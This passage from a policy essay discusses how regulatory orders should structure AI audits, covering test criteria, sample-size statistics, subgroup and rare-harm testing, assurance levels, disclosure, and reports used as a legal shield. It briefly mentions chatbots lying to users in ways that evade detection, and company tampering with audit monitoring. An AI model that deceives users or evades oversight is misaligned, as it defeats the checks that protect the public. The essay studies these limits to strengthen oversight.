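| Did the company train the model on forbidden data? | The training data and records of its origin | Data that a faulty filter let through |
| Does an age-estimation model stay within its error limits? | The model's results and raw records for accounts with independently confirmed ages | Accounts that the company left out of its totals |
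| Does a chatbot lie to users? | Replies, one hidden layer and examples of many kinds of lies | Lies with few clues in the text; new kinds may escape even with this access |
| Does the company act on safety incidents? | Incident records and private interviews with staff | Incidents that nobody wrote down |

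## To what standard, and what regulators do with the report

An assessor with excellent access can still produce a report of little use if the order sets a weak test. Suppose a regulator finds that a company's chatbot has given people dangerous answers to medical questions. Its order could set any of four kinds of criteria:

| What the order requires | What a clean report proves | How people could still come to harm |
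|---|---|---|
| A programme exists: the company has a written medical safety plan and a manager in charge of it | The plan and the manager exist | Nobody follows the plan |
| A programme works: staff review 500 medical conversations a week and correct the faults they find | Staff did the reviews and made the corrections | Reviewers don't recognise the dangerous answers |
| The product has a feature: every medical answer comes with advice to see a doctor | The advice appears | Users ignore it |
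| A measured outcome stays within a limit: at most 1% of medical answers are dangerous | The version tested was probably within the limit | With 10 million medical questions a day, 1% is 100,000 dangerous answers |

Facebook's 2012 order relied on criteria of the first two kinds, and PwC's favourable reports showed how little those criteria could prove. Chapman and colleagues, who reviewed nearly 100 court orders and settlements, repeat a warning that such programmes can become "box-checking exercises" and recommend them only alongside changes to the product. An assessor can easily confirm that staff training took place, but they leave it out of their recommended remedies because it has not led to structural change on its own.

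Features are also easy to check, and they directly change what users experience. Under its 2026 settlement with the states, Meta must generally block teenagers' access from midnight to 6 a.m. and hide like counts by default, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). An auditor can test both with a few accounts and the system's records. But the states sued over harm to teenagers' mental health, which these tests don't measure, and a teenager locked out of Instagram at midnight can open a competitor's app.

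An outcome limit, like the variance targets for Meta's housing ads, targets harm most directly, if the metric is good. Chapman and colleagues find that companies often define harm so narrowly that their metrics miss many users' complaints. They recommend regular surveys that don't depend on the company's cooperation, and experiments that exempt some users from design changes for at least a year. If those users report fewer problems than everyone else, the changes probably did some harm. The researchers acknowledge that such measurement is harder to administer than a simple ban. An order should probably include both, so that the regulator can see whether the harm has fallen and prove some breaches quickly.

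Someone also has to choose the limit. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) criticises the EU's AI Act and other major AI frameworks for requiring acceptable risk without giving a number for it. In aviation, by contrast, a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. The paper proposes that a public authority set the acceptable failure rate and the conditions of use, and that a statistical test then be used to determine whether the system passes. This division would suit an order, because how many dangerous answers society should tolerate is a value judgement, and an assessor paid by the company shouldn't make it.

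### How many cases a 1% limit needs

Suppose the order caps dangerous answers at 1%, and the assessor tests *n* independent questions without finding one. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who were reporting no complications from new operations. After 100 clean cases, the upper bound is 3%, so the chatbot could still be well over the cap. The assessor needs about 300 clean cases to bring the bound to 1%. The exact number is 299, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same number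 for tests of harmful replies.

A chatbot with a true error rate of 0.5% is well below the 1% limit, but it will fail this test about 78% of the time because a sample of 300 will contain at least one error. The assessor can allow for this with a larger sample, since one error in 473 cases or two in 628 also supports a rate below 1%. The assessor should fix the sample size in advance, because someone who keeps adding cases until the result looks good will pass too many systems.

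The order should also specify who has the burden of proof when the result is unclear. If a test finds three errors in 300 cases, the measured rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. With that result, the company fails if it has to prove compliance but passes if the regulator has to prove a breach.

### Subgroups, rare harms and updates

These calculations assume that the test cases are independent and resemble real use. If the assessor writes 30 questions and rewords each one ten times, the 300 results may carry little more information than 30. The mix of cases also affects the measured error rate. If the chatbot makes 45 errors on 9,000 English questions and 40 on 1,000 Spanish ones, its overall rate is 0.85%, which seems to meet the cap. But if 40% of real questions are in Spanish, the rate in use is about 1.9%. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational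 Design Domains* (2026) recommends re-weighting results this way when existing test cases don't match the expected conditions of use.

The number of cases grows quickly if the order demands more than one overall result:

| What the assessor must show | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|
| At most 1% overall | 299 |
| At most 1% in each of ten languages | 2,990 |
| At most 1% after each of twelve monthly updates | 3,588 |
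| At most 0.1% overall | 2,995 |
| At most one in a billion | About 3 billion |

A rule that allows no errors becomes unreasonable with many subgroups. Even a chatbot with an error rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the cap, in all ten languages would have about a 95% chance of making at least one error in the 2,990 cases. The order would have to permit a few errors and require larger samples.

Comparing groups takes even more cases. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of fairness audits for medical risk models, estimates that an auditor needs roughly 8,000 patients per group to reliably detect a gap of 0.05 on the study's fairness measure. The study's median subgroup had 308 patients, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) shows that some groups are too small for a test to detect discrimination at all. Even in a group of ten, a model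 that rejects 40% of people overall would have to reject eight of the ten before the test found it unfair. An assessor should report groups that are too small as untested, because readers could mistake "no significant difference" for evidence of equal treatment.

Sampling is impractical for very rare harms. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives three billion as the number of clean runs needed to support a failure limit of one in a billion, and suggests using mathematical proof to rule out failure for most inputs. If a proof covered all but a millionth of the inputs likely to occur, about 3,000 clean runs on the remainder would be enough. This could work for conventional software, but Levy and Perl note that exact proofs are impractical for neural networks of more than a few thousand neurons. Their statistical method estimates rare failures by fitting a curve to more common near-misses.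 It came within 1% of the exact answer on small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, but it depends on the curve having the right shape, and for language models it doesn't always.

Skilled attackers can provide better evidence than a long list of standard questions. In an invented example from Kaur, an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the system is safe rise ninefold. A standard test for a harm that occurs once in 1,000 replies would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful reply to provide as much evidence. But the attack can't show how often ordinary users encounter the harm, so checking compliance with a percentage cap still requires a random sample.

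Every result also describes a particular version of the product. The company might keep the same model but change its hidden instructions, a safety filter or the rule that sends some questions to a cheaper model. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and want findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. Repeating the test takes little work if software can score the answers, but if a doctor needs ten minutes to judge each one, 299 answers take about 50 hours. An order could require the full test only after major changes, with smaller automated checks in between.

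### Reasonable and limited assurance

Financial auditing has two standard levels of assurance, which require different amounts of evidence. In an ordinary audit of a company's accounts, the auditor aims for reasonable assurance, the level BDO sought in its audit of X. The auditor tests records and controls, seeks confirmation from outsiders such as banks, and gives a positive opinion that the accounts are fair. In a review, which provides limited assurance, the accountant mostly questions management and looks for figures that don't make sense. The conclusion is weaker, usually that nothing came to the accountant's attention to suggest the accounts are wrong.

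For the chatbot, an assessor seeking reasonable assurance would draw a fresh sample of questions and have doctors score the answers. For limited assurance, the assessor might only need to read the company's own test results and ask how staff produced them. Neither term corresponds to a fixed probability. A high level of assurance also doesn't make up for weak criteria, and in BDO's audit, X had developed the benchmarks itself.

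Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for developers of the most capable models:

| Level | Duration | Main evidence | What could escape | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests of several model versions through an API, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
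| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to internals, tests without safeguards, samples of logs, incident records, repeats of the company's own tests | Problems outside the samples; hidden systems; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models and training data, continuous monitoring, internal safety communications | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
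| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They called the cost figures very uncertain. In January 2026 they recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 was very difficult at best and AAL-4 was not yet feasible.

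The levels apply to a whole company, partly because an auditor can be right about the main product and miss a riskier version built for one customer. Orders are usually narrower. RealPage's monitor, for example, can study source code for three years, which resembles AAL-3, but has no reason to examine the rest of the company's work. A regulator could therefore copy a level's list of evidence without adopting its label. AAL-1 seems too weak for most orders because its auditors largely take the company's statements at face value, and an order normally follows an allegation that the company broke the law.

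### How seldom AI audits follow a standard

AI auditing has no settled equivalent of the financial rules. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 about audits that look beyond the model to how it works with other software, its users and its surroundings. At most two of the 58 (fewer than 5%) referred to an established standard or certification. More than half did not identify the auditor. Nearly 75% used internal auditing, and most of the audits lacked an independent outside auditor.

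The 58 documents described more than 28 approaches and 33 qualities to assess, such as accuracy, fairness and trust. One audit listed 18. Two competent auditors could therefore examine the same product and reach conclusions that nobody could compare.

The review provides less evidence of how companies conduct audits in practice, since about two-thirds of the documents only proposed a method. Davis and colleagues also finished their searches in November 2024, before ISO/IEC 42006 was published, and excluded ISO standards from the 58. Still, a regulator can't safely assume everyone will know what "an independent audit under generally accepted standards" means, so the order itself has to name the auditor's role, the criteria and the level of assurance.

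### From the draft to a changed order

The company usually sees a draft of the report. Brundage and colleagues favour giving it a structured chance to correct factual errors, with protection against undue influence on the conclusions. This is fair, since an assessor may misread a log or test a feature that was switched off, but the company can also use the chance to bargain over wording. If the assessor has to give the regulator the draft, the company's comments and the final text, the regulator can see whether a "serious failure" became an "area for improvement" and ask why.

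That wording can determine whether the company has to act. Under Meta's 2026 settlement, a material weakness obliges Meta to write a corrective-action plan, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise "non-binding", according to Tech Policy Press' *What's in Meta's teen social media settlement*. Meta has a strong reason, then, to argue that a weakness isn't material. An order can reduce such arguments by defining some failures as material in advance, such as any breach of a numerical limit. After a correction, the assessor should retest with new cases, because the company may have fixed only the cases its system failed.

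If the company doesn't correct the problem, the regulator can use the report as evidence, though it will often need more. A company facing a penalty will challenge the sample, the scoring and the assessor's competence, so the assessor should keep the test cases, the outputs and a record of the exact version tested. If the order sets a 1% cap, the regulator has to prove that the company exceeded it, but if the order requires a "reasonable" programme, the regulator has to prove the weaknesses and persuade a court that they made the programme unreasonable. The company will respond by pointing to everything that worked.

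A report can also support a change to the order. The courts that enter Meta's consent judgments keep the power to enforce or modify them, JURIST reports, but a contested change can take years, as the FTC found after it proposed changes to Facebook's order in 2023. Writing the consequences of test results into the original order is quicker. The chatbot order could double the sample size and extend the assessor's term by a year after two failed tests in a row, and halve the frequency of testing after four clean tests. The company would know these terms when it signed, and the regulator would not have to reopen the settlement.

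### What the public should see

Public reports let outsiders check the assessor as well as the company. Researchers could notice that an assessor had used too few cases, or that the same method had missed a fault at another company. Chapman and colleagues point to tobacco litigation, where settlements from 1998 onwards required manufacturers to release internal documents. The University of California, San Francisco now hosts these documents, and hundreds of publications have used them. Settlements over e-cigarettes and opioids created similar archives.

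There are good reasons to keep some things secret. Attackers could exploit published weaknesses, and published test questions could end up in the next model's training data, which would spoil the test. Publication may also discourage companies from looking for problems. Chapman and colleagues report that companies are already cutting internal research into harm because plaintiffs use it against them in court. An order can counter this by requiring companies to make the measurements.

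Most of the information readers need to judge a report is not very sensitive. The public version could give the criteria, the dates and version tested, the number of cases and errors in each group, how the assessor scored the cases, and any evidence the company refused to provide. The test questions, source code and details of unfixed weaknesses could stay in the full version. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators, but when the assessment is done under an order, the regulator should always get it.

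Compliance reports can become formulaic and hard for the public to understand, so publishing more pages wouldn't achieve much. Chapman and colleagues suggest that companies also regularly publish figures on the harms at issue in the case, as some American police departments do under civil rights settlements.

### When a favourable report becomes a shield

A company can use a favourable report in negotiations, in court and in public, often to support claims that go beyond what the assessor examined, as OpenAI did with METR's report. Even a regulator may accept a defence based on such a report, as Commissioner Ohlhausen did in her LifeLock dissent.

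The regulator's own conduct can strengthen the protection a report gives the company. If the regulator's staff approved the assessor, received three clean reports and never objected, the company can say it had every reason to think it was complying, though the staff may simply not have had time to read the reports closely. American courts are generally reluctant to let officials' silence prevent the government from enforcing the law, so this is usually a weak legal defence. It may still persuade a judge to set a lower penalty or a busy agency to pursue another company instead.

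A clause along these lines would help:

> The regulator's receipt of a report, its approval of an assessor or work plan, and its failure to object are not findings that the company has complied with this order or the law. The company may not present them as such to a court or the public.

The order could also require the company to state the report's scope and date whenever it cites the report in public. It could make each favourable finding expire at the next major update, so that the company couldn't use earlier test results to defend the new model.

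Companies can fairly object that such a clause leaves them uncertain even after they have paid for an assessment and followed all its advice. A reasonable compromise is to let the company ask the regulator in writing about a specific practice, disclosing all the relevant facts. If the regulator approves the practice in writing, the company could rely on that approval until the facts change or the regulator gives notice that it has withdrawn it. The order could set a deadline for the reply of, say, 60 days, and let the company take the question to the court if the regulator misses it.
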